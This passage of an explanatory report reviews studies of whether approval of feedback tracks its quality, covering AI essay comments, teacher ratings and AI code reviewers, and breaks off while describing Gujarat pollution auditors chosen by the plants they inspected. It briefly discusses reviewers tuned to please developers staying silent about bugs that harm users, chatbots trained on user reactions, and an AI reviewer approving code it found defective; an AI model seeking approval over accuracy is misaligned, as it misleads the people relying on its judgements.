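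The researchers also hired four English teachers, each with at least nine years' experience, to rate 581 of the comments. The teachers served as outside experts and weren't grading the essays. For each comment, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was factually correct, and scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Students had viewed, liked or disliked about half of the 581 comments.

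On average, teachers rated the comments that students liked 4.12, those that students disliked 3.83, and those that students viewed without rating 4.04. The 0.29-point gap between liked and disliked comments was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). None of the yes-or-no answers was significantly related to likes and dislikes either.

### Different standards or poor measurements

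Coyne and colleagues conclude that students' clicks and teachers' ratings measure fundamentally different things, and that expert ratings alone may miss what learners find helpful. They may be right, but the same result could arise if both groups valued the same things and the study measured their opinions badly.

There were very few dislikes. If the teachers rated all 45 disliked comments and 150 liked ones, and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, a real gap of 0.3 points between the two groups would reach statistical significance less than half the time. The comments also varied too little in accuracy. Nearly all the students who explained a dislike said the comment was wrong, but teachers judged only about a dozen of the 295 comments in this comparison to be factually incorrect.

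The teachers also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.65 on whether a comment was factually correct but only 0.45 on overall quality. When they went back over some of their disagreements, they stood by their ratings and gave reasons, so part of the disagreement was about how to teach. Where teachers disagree in this way, there is no single standard for students' ratings to match.

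The best evidence for the researchers' interpretation comes from comparing three ways of writing the comments, which the course rotated from essay to essay. All three began with OpenAI's GPT-4o correcting the student's sentences. In the template version, ordinary software then filled in a stock phrase for each type of error. In the other two, GPT-4o also wrote the comments, either from the whole corrected sentence or separately for each correction.

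| How the comment was written | Likes per 100 views | Likes as a share of ratings | Teachers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock template | 3.1 | 90% | 3.14 |
| AI, from the whole sentence | 2.7 | 95% | 4.51 |
| AI, one comment per correction | 2.5 | 93% | 4.36 |

Teachers scored the template comments more than a point lower than the AI-written ones, probably because only 28% of the template comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% of the AI-written ones. Students liked the template comments almost as often. Perhaps a student who wants to fix a verb before the deadline has little use for an explanation. A thumbs-up is also a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish adequate comments from excellent ones.

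Students explained 20 of their dislikes by saying the comment was wrong, and having teachers check those comments would be a better test. If most of the comments were correct, the students were unreliable judges of grammar. If the teachers found real mistakes, the students' rare complaints would be more informative than their frequent likes.

### Better drafts, same quiz scores

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* measures the feedback in two independent ways, through the revised draft and a later quiz. The trial took place in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote first and final drafts of two essays, for 1,366 submissions in all. Their teaching assistant gave feedback on one essay with AI suggestions from a tool called FeedbackWriter, and on the other without them.

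The instructors listed the points a good essay should make, for example that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. For each point, GPT-4o looked for relevant sentences in the essay and judged whether they made the point correctly. If they didn't, it drafted a question that hinted at the problem without giving the answer, such as "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" The assistant could use the draft, edit it or ignore it, and students saw only comments that an assistant had approved. Assistants overruled 11% of the AI's judgements.

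Students improved their drafts more when their assistant had the AI's help. Average scores rose from 47% to 69% with that help and from 50% to 67% without it. After adjusting for first-draft quality and for differences between students and between assistants, the researchers estimated the benefit at five percentage points, or about two more items from the instructors' list.

They also express the benefit as an effect size of d = 0.50, which they compare to moving a student from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. This kind of effect size is the gain divided by a standard deviation, so it depends on which standard deviation is used. Scores on the final drafts had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the five-point gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle to roughly the 62nd percentile. The 0.50 figure presumably uses the variation that remained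 after the adjustments.

The quiz, on the same economics, came the day after the final draft was due. Its graders did not know which feedback a student had received. The AI's help made no detectable difference to quiz scores. Raw averages were slightly higher with it (59% against 56%), but more of those quizzes belonged to the first assignment, whose quiz was much easier. Adjusted for that and for draft quality, the difference was −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +0.7.

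Adjusting for the quality of the final draft removes whatever students learned by writing a better one, so it could hide a benefit, but only a very small one in this case. A final draft that was ten points better went with a quiz score only 0.9 points higher, so a draft five points better would predict a quiz score less than half a point higher.

So the AI's help looks worthwhile when judged by revised drafts but useless when judged by the quiz. Both results may be right. The researchers suggest that students practised each idea only once while revising, which was enough to fix a paragraph but too little to learn from. The amount of feedback may also have mattered. Assistants with AI suggestions wrote 286 words of feedback per essay, compared with 157 without, and a student who is told about more gaps can fill more of them without understanding them better.

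GPT-4o may also have overstated the drafts' improvement, because it scored them using the same procedure that had produced the suggestions. If it wrongly decided that an essay lacked some point and the assistant passed the comment on, the student might add a sentence that satisfied GPT-4o without improving the essay. The researchers found that its scoring agreed with 85% of 2,100 judgements by a human expert. But they report one figure for all the essays, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o was more lenient with the drafts it had helped to shape. The expert's own scores for the two groups would be more convincing.

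For these students, the quiz is closer to the purpose of the exercise, which is to learn, because nobody else needs their essays on almond milk. But other people will use a research paper or a program, so improving one is valuable even if its author learns nothing.

### Learners who preferred the AI

That trial measured learning but not students' satisfaction. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, measured both. They recruited 197 students online and paid them to spend about an hour learning about when pictures help people understand a text. Everyone took a test, worked through 13 practice questions with feedback, and took the same test again.

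OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the feedback for 110 of the learners, which came with the most relevant lecture slide and an optional spoken explanation. The other 87 got comments that educators had written in advance for an existing course, with a link to all the slides. The learners knew whether their feedback came from AI or from people.

| | AI feedback | Educators' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.46 | 4.19 |
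| Specificity (1–5) | 4.28 | 3.78 |
| Motivation (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.70 |
| Correctness (1–5) | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Mental effort (1–10) | 6.17 | 7.22 |

Both groups did better on the second test, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.34). The title calls this "equivalent learning", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The estimate favours the AI by about 0.14 standard deviations, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 in the educators' favour to 0.42 in the AI's. Learners were more satisfied with the AI feedback, by about 0.28 standard deviations. Its advantage in learning could have been just as large, but the trial was too imprecise to show whether there was one.

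The study also provides little evidence about educators who respond to a particular student. The educators' comments never changed, so a learner who tried an open question again got the same comment, while GPT-5 responded to each new answer. Learners may have preferred feedback about their own answer, whoever wrote it.

### Longer comments and equal ratings

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse, with experts preferring the AI-assisted feedback and students indifferent. In the trial, 11 teaching assistants graded homework for a university machine learning course. They had to score every answer, but written comments were optional and had been rare. For a random half of 2,828 answers, the teaching assistant saw an AI-drafted comment after finishing the grading.

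Assistants commented on 32% of answers when they had a draft, compared with 22% when they didn't. Their comments were also longer with a draft, averaging about 200 characters instead of 116. But students rated the usefulness of the comments they received about the same, at 3.48 out of 5 with AI help and 3.47 without.

Three people who ran or supervised the course then compared 105 pairs of comments without knowing which had involved AI. The comments in each pair were on two answers to the same question that had earned the same score. The judges preferred the AI-assisted comment in 62% of pairs and the other in 4%, and had no preference in the rest. Most preferences were mild, and the judges usually preferred a comment because it was more specific.

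As at ICLR, the judges compared two texts side by side, so a slight advantage in detail could decide their choice. Students rated one comment at a time. Length may also have influenced the judges, since the researchers didn't match the comments for it. The students' ratings show no sign of length bias, but the comments differed in length by only a sentence or so, much less than the padding at NeurIPS.

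The students' average rating also leaves out what may be the main benefit of the AI drafts, which is that more mistakes get a comment. When an answer contained a mistake, the student got a comment 84% of the time if the assistant had an AI draft and 65% of the time otherwise. Students can't rate a comment that nobody wrote, so producing more comments of the same quality doesn't raise the average.

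The assistants' own ratings are just as hard to interpret. Graduate assistants rated the drafts lower than undergraduate assistants did (2.79 against 3.25 out of 5) but used them in 82% of their comments, twice as often as the undergraduates. They may have done so because they were short of time. Overall, the drafts saved no time, because assistants had to check and edit them. In about 4% of cases, assistants said the draft made them want to lower a grade they had already given.

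### Feedback that works like a checklist

More specific comments aren't necessarily better at identifying what a student has misunderstood. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared teachers' and AI comments on 3,041 exam answers at a Spanish university. These were short answers to computing questions, not essays. Three inexpensive models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and Google each commented on every answer after reading the question and the instructor's ideal answer. The AI comments mostly listed what an answer had covered and what it had left out.

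The difference was largest for the weakest answers, those to which the instructor gave 0, 1 or 2 out of 10.

| Content of comments on the weakest answers | Teachers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a misconception | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Suggests an improvement | 3.3% | 60–77% |
| Includes praise | 22.6% | 47–57% |

A student who believes that a unit test checks the whole program needs to be corrected. The student might well like a comment that praises their definition and suggests adding an example, but that comment wouldn't correct the mistake.

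These percentages are rough because the researchers sorted comments by searching for words. A comment counted as pointing out a misconception if it contained words such as "incorrect" or "confuse", so one that explained the error in other terms would not count. Teachers also wrote 59 words on average and the AI models 23 to 28, so the teachers had more chances to use one of these words. Nobody checked whether the teachers' diagnoses were right. Comparing an answer with an ideal one naturally produces a list of omissions, so a stronger model, or one given different instructions, might have diagnosed more.

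The AI comments were shorter, so their apparent thoroughness came from the format. Each model gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, as a careful examiner might. But the scores were highly correlated (0.82 to 0.99), so the three together contained little more information than one. A student who got 4 for reasoning and 4 for terminology might think she had two problems, when the model had in effect made a single judgement of her answer.

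Length may matter more in other comparisons. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Wan and Chen in which four student researchers compared 16 pairs of human and AI comments on answers to a physics question. They judged the two kinds of comment equally correct but the AI comments more helpful, possibly because the human comments tended to be shorter.

Teachers may also distrust the detailed feedback that students like. In *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026), students praised an AI writing tool for its detailed, specific comments. Their teachers appreciated the time it saved, but some worried that very specific suggestions left students less to work out for themselves. Both groups could be right about the same comment, since an instruction that is easy to follow takes less thought.

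### Thirteen essays in one semester

Most surveys ask for an opinion once, often while the tool is still new. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 first-year humanities students in Estonia through 13 homework essays. For each essay, students pasted their text and standard instructions into a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, and wrote a sentence or two about whether the feedback was useful.

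The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify the 2,988 responses as favourable (57%), mixed or neutral (34%) or unfavourable (9%). But the share whose main point was that the feedback gave students something usable fell from 67% on the first essay to 43% on the last. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth essay. A survey in the first week would have produced much more favourable results than one at the end.

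Karjus and colleagues think students probably became more discerning, though they acknowledge that students may also have grown tired of the task. In the machine-learning course, the teaching assistants' average rating of the AI drafts also fell, from 3.38 to 2.76 over four homeworks.

Another possibility is that many students had stopped writing the essays themselves. A program that detects AI-written text classified 8.5% of the first essays and 40.3% of the last as probably AI-generated. The program doesn't officially support Estonian, but it made no mistakes when the researchers tested it on 25 human-written and 25 fully AI-generated texts. Students who haven't written an essay have little reason to care how it could be improved. Responding to the feedback was a required part of the homework, so some students may have had AI write the response too.

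Favourable responses did not predict deeper reflection in a student's next essay. This is weak evidence that approval is uninformative, because 94% of the essays were at the same level of depth, which left almost no variation to predict. Students could also easily get full marks without reflecting more deeply, and they did not have to revise anything.

After the fourth essay, midway through the first half of the course, the researchers had rewritten the instructions to make the feedback more specific to each essay. Complaints that the feedback was generic, which had been common, became less frequent, but students were not significantly more likely to call it helpful.

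### Ratings of teachers and what students learn

Universities have asked students to rate their teachers since the 1920s, so there is far more evidence on whether those ratings track learning than on whether ratings of AI feedback do. The best studies use courses with many sections, each taught by a different teacher, and the same final exam for all of them. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the sections that give their teachers higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

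In 1981 Peter Cohen combined 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43. Universities relied on that figure for decades. Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that it came largely from small studies. Two studies from 1953, for example, covered five sections each and found correlations of 0.90 and −0.80. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so the small studies they publish tend to have implausibly high correlations.

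After correcting for this problem, Uttl and colleagues reduced Cohen's 0.43 to 0.27. In studies later collected by Dennis Clayson, the average correlation was 0.33 when every study counted equally but 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. At 0.13, ratings would account for less than 2% of the differences in exam results between sections. Uttl and colleagues also newly analyzed 97 studies and found no significant correlation. They suggest that institutions focused on learning may want to stop using the ratings to judge teachers.

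*Validation of a Short Scale for Student Evaluation of Teaching Ratings* reports a larger correlation, 0.26, between sections' ratings and their final results at a polytechnic, close to Cohen's corrected figure. A correlation of that size would still make ratings a poor basis for choosing between two teachers, but ratings averaged over many classes could be useful.

The answer also depends on when researchers measure learning. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviews studies that followed students into later courses. Students of highly rated teachers did best on the final exam, but students of teachers with relatively low ratings did best in later related courses. Kornell and Hausman speculate that some teachers make a course harder in ways that help students remember it but lower the ratings they give. They would keep the ratings but not judge teachers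 by them alone.

If that explanation is right, it also applies to comments on essays. FeedbackWriter gave students questions where it could have given them answers, which made more work for them. Students might rate a tool higher if its comments specified what to write, and a developer who trained the tool on their likes would then be training it to do that.

Experiments on active learning, in which students solve problems in class instead of listening to a lecture, test this idea more directly. In a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues, undergraduates in active classes learned more than those in lectures but felt that they had learned less. Similarly, in a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity thought they had learned a great deal, compared with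 77% in classes with little.

Medical students reacted differently in the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. They felt that they learned more in the active sessions, regardless of their earlier grades. The researchers suggest that these students may have been better at judging their own learning because they already had a degree and a year of medical school. The subject matter could also explain the difference.

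## Code review: developers' replies and the bugs found

Feedback on code is easy to study because open-source projects publicly record each comment on a change and the edits that follow.

On GitHub, a website where developers share code, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the old lines next to the new ones. Other people, and now AI systems, can comment on particular lines. The developer can edit the code, reply to the comment or ignore it. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge the change into the version that people use. The developer is the recipient of the feedback, the maintainer is the supervisor, and the program's users are affected parties.

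In one pull request, a developer wrote a function to fetch details of a polling district's electoral board. The AI reviewer CodeRabbit commented that the function ignored failed requests, and supplied a few lines of code to record the error. The developer replied that the program was still a prototype and they didn't want error handling yet.

### Replies to CodeRabbit

That exchange comes from *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 31,073 CodeRabbit comments and developers' replies to them. CodeRabbit posted the comments on 239 open-source projects from September 2023 to September 2025. The researchers sorted 297 of the replies by hand and had GPT-5.1 sort the rest.

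Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, for example by changing the code or opening a ticket to do so later. They referred another 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. The rejection figure may be too high, because the researchers told GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or addressed another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would count as rejecting its comment.

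The study covers only the comments that developers replied to, which were 9.3% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit made in these projects. These replies probably overrepresent rejections, because a developer who agrees with a comment can just fix the code, while one who disagrees has more reason to explain why, especially as CodeRabbit stores such explanations to guide its later reviews. But developers also ignore useless comments without replying. If they accepted all the unanswered comments, the true acceptance rate would be 94%, and if they accepted none, it would be 3.4%.

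Lin and colleagues kept only projects in which people had addressed CodeRabbit by name in more than 20 pull requests. This excluded projects that had tried the tool briefly and given up on it, where its comments may have been less welcome.

### Wrong comments and unwanted comments

A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers sorted the 17,500 rejections by the reason the developer gave.

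| Reason for rejecting the comment | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen a weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another way of writing it | 18.3% |
| It had nothing to do with the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already fixed or reported the problem | 4.7% |

False alarms, which make up about 24% of the comments that got a reply, clearly count against the feedback. In one, CodeRabbit warned that a program might load new pages forever, but the server signaled when to stop.

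Lin and colleagues also class the last two reasons in the table as invalid suggestions, which brings the invalid share to 58%, though those comments can be true. Repeating a known problem wastes the developer's time, so it lowers precision. A real bug outside the purpose of the change is harder to classify, because the developer may reasonably want to deal with it elsewhere but a user would still want it fixed.

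The remaining 42% of rejected comments were valid but didn't fit the project's practice. When the disagreement is about style, the developer's preference should usually settle it, and the comment wasted a little time. A deliberate shortcut is different because it may harm other people. The developer of the electoral program had a good reason to reject the comment about failed requests. But if the prototype went into service unchanged, election officials would have been better off if the developer had accepted the comment. Such rejections show that the tool didn't know the developer's plans, but are weak evidence that its comments were bad.

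Nobody checked whether the developers were right, so a real bug that a developer wrongly dismissed counts as a false alarm. Developers do make this mistake. In her talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz said that she had several times thought an AI comment on her own code was wrong, and learned it was right only after looking into it for an hour. She leads work on OpenAI's code reviewer, so she had more reason than most developers to keep looking.

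Developers rejected comments about whether the code worked and comments about how easy it would be to maintain at nearly the same rate (56% and 57%), but for different reasons. They called 35% of the comments about whether the code worked invalid, compared with 25% of those about maintenance. They more often rejected comments about maintenance because they had other plans or tastes. A tool's maker would need to improve how the tool analyzes code to reduce the invalid comments, and give it more information about the project to reduce the others.

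CodeRabbit still found many problems that developers agreed were real. Developers accepted nearly 4,900 (36%) of its roughly 13,500 comments about missing or faulty functions.

### Predicting which comments developers will reject

Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could withhold them. The best model, which took the comment and the code it referred to as input, flagged 87% of the comments that developers had rejected. Of all the comments it flagged, developers had rejected 68%.

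That is only a little better than flagging every comment, which would catch all the rejected ones and be right slightly more than half the time, for an F1 score of about 70%. The filter would also remove a lot of good feedback. If developers rejected 56 of every 100 comments, it would withhold about 72, including 23 of the 44 they would have accepted or discussed.

Better predictions would solve only part of the problem. The model learned from developers' replies, and developers reject true but unwanted comments as well as false ones. A model that copied their judgement perfectly would have withheld the comment about failed requests in the electoral program.

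### Changes to the code

Researchers can use later edits, rather than replies, to measure how often developers act on review comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments by four AI tools with 1,166 comments by people, from the same 51 projects and periods. The study used language models to assess whether later edits addressed each comment.

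Developers acted on 60% of the human comments, but on only 0.9% to 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool. These are percentages of all comments, including praise and vague remarks, although Sun and colleagues describe them in their discussion as percentages of valid comments. A comment counted as valid if it made a specific suggestion, even a wrong one. Among valid comments with a clear outcome, developers acted on about 79% of those from people and about 9% of those from the AI tools.

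Much of the gap is probably due to poor tools. They ran on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and the most popular one sent the model only a short, generic request for a review. A common output was a statement that the model couldn't suggest much without more context. The tool with the best uptake gave the model more than 400 words of instructions and attached its comments to particular lines.

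But human reviewers also have more power than these tools. A maintainer can refuse to merge a change until the developer deals with her comment, while a developer can usually ignore a bot. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect the reviewer's authority, in which case the comparison overstates how much better the human comments were.

Uptake also depends on how researchers define it. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three newer AI tools, Copilot, Cursor and Codex. They counted 71% of the comments as useful because a person had either marked the discussion as resolved or written that the problem was fixed. But developers can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so this figure probably includes comments they only wanted to dismiss.

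| Study | Sign that the developer accepted the comment | Comments counted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | A reply showing agreement | AI comments with replies | 36.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | A later edit that dealt with it | All AI comments | 0.9–19.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | A later edit that dealt with it | All human comments | 60.0% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A discussion marked resolved, or a statement that it was fixed | AI comments | 71% |

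Both the tools and the measures differ, so the table can't show which tool is best. The differences in measures show why a claim that developers accept most of a tool's comments means little without a definition of acceptance.

Sun et al. and Cynthia et al. both found that developers were less likely to act on long comments. Length seems to have worked differently at NeurIPS, where padding reviews raised their ratings. Someone who has to carry out a suggestion may value brevity more than someone who only has to rate it. But long comments may concern harder problems, so these results don't prove that shortening a comment would get it accepted.

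Developers were more likely to act on comments that included code. In the study of the four older tools, they acted on 23% of valid AI comments that were mostly code and 4% of those with none. Code is more specific, but it is also easier to paste in. Uptake therefore partly measures how little work a suggestion takes, and developers may not act on a comment about a serious design fault that would take a week to repair.

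Experienced developers took less of the advice. People with the fewest previous contributions to a project took 16% of the four tools' advice, while those with the most took 3%. Like the experienced reviewers at ICLR, they may have had less to fix or been too confident to consider the advice.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

OpenAI has published both approval and uptake figures for one tool, the code reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the tool. It checks every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day.

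Over 80% of people's reactions to its comments were positive, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. These figures needn't conflict, since people may like a comment but decide not to act on it, or may dislike a comment and not react. The post doesn't give the share of comments that got any reaction. In the university English course, nearly all the ratings were likes too, but students rated very few comments.

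The 52.7% is harder to dismiss, since changing code takes more effort than clicking a thumb icon. But developers often had Codex make the change, which lowers the effort and may lead some to accept suggestions they haven't checked. Uptake was 53% on pull requests written by people and 46% on those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on AI-written code, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of pull request may differ.

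OpenAI deliberately let its new code reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms. The company reasoned that developers stop using a tool that is slow or often wrong, and it then catches no bugs at all. CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier model for criticising code, influenced the methods but was unsuitable for everyday use. Letting the new reviewer read the whole project and run code made it better at finding critical problems and reduced its false alarms, so catching bugs and avoiding false alarms don't always conflict. OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in the separate checkers it uses to train code-writing models.

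To measure precision, OpenAI hired experienced engineers to judge the comments, but Trębacz said they found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they weren't responsible for the code. This is one reason OpenAI relies on reactions and code changes from the people who know the code. The scientists judging the Nature-family reviews were also outside experts and had the same disadvantage.

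The company's recall test also depends on people's judgement. It measures how many known problems the reviewer finds, and those are problems that an earlier AI reviewer raised and people confirmed. If code authors tend to dismiss a certain kind of bug, the test will include few examples of it, and a reviewer that misses them will lose few points.

### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues express the choice between speaking and staying silent as a formula for the value of a comment:

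$$V = P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment prevents. $C_{\text{checking}}$ is the cost of checking whether the comment is correct, which the developer incurs either way. $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is any further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless edit. A correct comment can have a negative value, and the paper's example is one about a typing error in somebody's private research notes.

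In an invented case, an AI reviewer suspects that a change to a backup program will delete some users' files. There is a 10% chance that it is right. Checking takes the developer 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug is real, repairing it later will take the developer 30 minutes. Counting only the developer's time, the comment is worth

$$0.1 \times 30 - 5 - 0.9 \times 10 = -11$$

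so the reviewer should stay silent. But if the bug would cost the developer and all the users 500 minutes between them, the value is

$$0.1 \times 500 - 5 - 0.9 \times 10 = +36$$

and the reviewer should speak up. The code and the evidence are the same in both calculations. Only the choice of whose costs to count has changed.

By the same formula, with these values for checking and false alarms, a comment is worth making if the chance that it is correct is greater than $15 / (C_{\text{saved}} + 10)$. This threshold is 37.5% if only the developer's time counts and about 3% if everyone's does. A reviewer tuned to please developers would therefore stay silent about many suspected bugs that users would want checked.

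OpenAI's formula doesn't specify whose costs to include, so a company could count its customers' losses. But positive reactions and code changes come from developers, who may give little weight to losses they don't bear. A good engineer will often think of the users anyway, and an employer can require it, but a volunteer or someone facing a deadline has less reason to do so.

OpenAI's case for precision still applies when users count. Nine out of ten such warnings would be false, and a developer who received them all day would soon stop reading. She might then miss a warning that was almost certainly right, and users would suffer. That loss is part of the damage a false alarm does. In the example, if each false alarm did more than 50 minutes' worth of damage in total, the comment would not be worth making, even if we counted everyone's losses. Users need a reviewer that developers will listen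 to, so the best threshold for users is probably higher than 3%, though it may be well below the one developers would choose.

AI review can also add to maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compares projects before and after they adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which became available in February 2025. Maintainers got through people's pull requests faster, but adoption also sharply increased the number of pull requests. Contributions from people later declined, while those from automated accounts stayed high and took longer to merge. A developer could be delighted with quick AI comments that leave the maintainer with more work. The formula values each comment separately, so it doesn't account for this effect.

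### Comments that authors never see

Human reviewers often decide which AI comments reach the author. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590. When asked how they used AI for reviewing, 46% of respondents said they generated comments and posted only some of them, 39% said they edited comments before posting, and 23% said they let the AI post without any editing. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

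Reviewers filter the AI's comments to remove mistakes and to avoid annoying their colleagues. One interviewee was embarrassed when an agent acting on their behalf posted many comments of doubtful value on somebody's pull request. Another let an AI reviewer post by itself until colleagues complained that it was wordy, and now runs it privately and filters the results. In the survey, 11% of respondents had scaled back AI review after negative feedback or had seen others do so. But only 19% encountered frustration from pull request authors at least half the time.

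If a reviewer discards half of an AI system's comments and rewrites the rest, the code's author is judging the reviewer's choices as much as the AI. Dropping false comments should improve precision, but a reviewer who drops a true comment because the author would resent it puts the working relationship ahead of users' interests. Newman and colleagues don't report how often each happens.

AI can also make criticism easier to deliver. One interviewee described telling authors, "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". More respondents agreed (31%) than disagreed (12%) that authors now take comments less personally. Reviewers might therefore pass on some criticisms they would once have kept to themselves.

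Of the reviewers surveyed, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Reviews could still improve if people caught what the AI missed, but 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. The study had no independent measure of whether the reviews had improved.

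One interviewee said that some AI comments look sensible but are wrong, and that developers who follow them introduce new problems. Every study that counts code changes as a success would count these harmful changes too.

### Planted bugs and later defects

Researchers can test AI reviewers on code with known bugs instead of relying on anyone's approval. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected about 99% of the buggy programs, but also some correct ones. The researchers estimated that if 10 of 100 programs had a bug, a reviewer that explained its verdict and proposed a fix would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the correct ones. About a third of its rejections would be mistakes, compared with 12% if 30 of the programs had a bug. A reviewer of the same ability therefore looks less precise to developers who write fewer bugs.

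An AI reviewer can identify a bug and still approve the code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong software repairs. At one setting, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong repairs, although it had identified the defect in 16 of its reviews. It may have treated the affected behaviour as something the task didn't require. A developer who read those reviews could have caught the bugs, but a company that relied only on the verdicts would have merged the faulty code.

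The evidence on bugs that appear after a merge is weak. Trębacz and colleagues say, without giving figures, that fewer of OpenAI's merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. The fact that code was merged is poor evidence that it is free of bugs. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) found that merged AI-written bug fixes had introduced new problems, some of them severe.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system that combines an AI reviewer with other automatic checks and can merge a change without human review. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. These changes caused serious incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them at one third the rate.

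Most or all of that difference could come from how RADAR selects changes. It accepts only those that a separate model rates as unlikely to cause trouble. For code written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%. The AI reviewer then rejects any change in which it detects a risk, such as a security weakness. The remaining changes, which include tidying up and deleting unused code, would rarely cause incidents whoever reviewed them. The figures suggest that Meta can identify safe changes, which is useful, but not that AI review makes a given change safer. To show that, Adams and colleagues would have to compare these changes with equally safe ones that people had reviewed.

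*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole company, so its results don't depend on which changes went to the AI. In June 2025 the company set out to double its developers' output with AI. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also wrote less when they did review, and the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

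Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and follow-up fixes didn't become more common, so the company seems to have avoided a sudden drop in quality. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the human reviews that stopped may have been catching few bugs. The AI that wrote most of the new code was also improving over the same period. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

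A company could tell these explanations apart by posting AI comments on a random half of its pull requests and counting the bugs that users report in each half over the following year. It could also have the AI review the other half, keep those comments hidden, and later check how many of the bugs reported there the AI had flagged. For the comments that developers saw and dismissed as false alarms, it could check how many of the same lines later needed repair.

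## When the judge depends on approval: auditors in Gujarat and two chatbots

If a company uses developers' approval to train its next code reviewer, that approval affects future reviews as well as rating past ones. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar reason to please the factories they inspected, which chose and paid them. OpenAI and Meta made two chatbots depend on approval by training them on users' reactions. These cases mostly concern pollution readings and conversation rather than comments on people's work, but they show what can happen when a judge depends on approval.

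### Auditors whom the factory hired

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant was the recipient of the judgement, the regulator was the supervisor, and people living nearby were affected parties.

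Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants kept the old system, and the other half got four changes:

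- Assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
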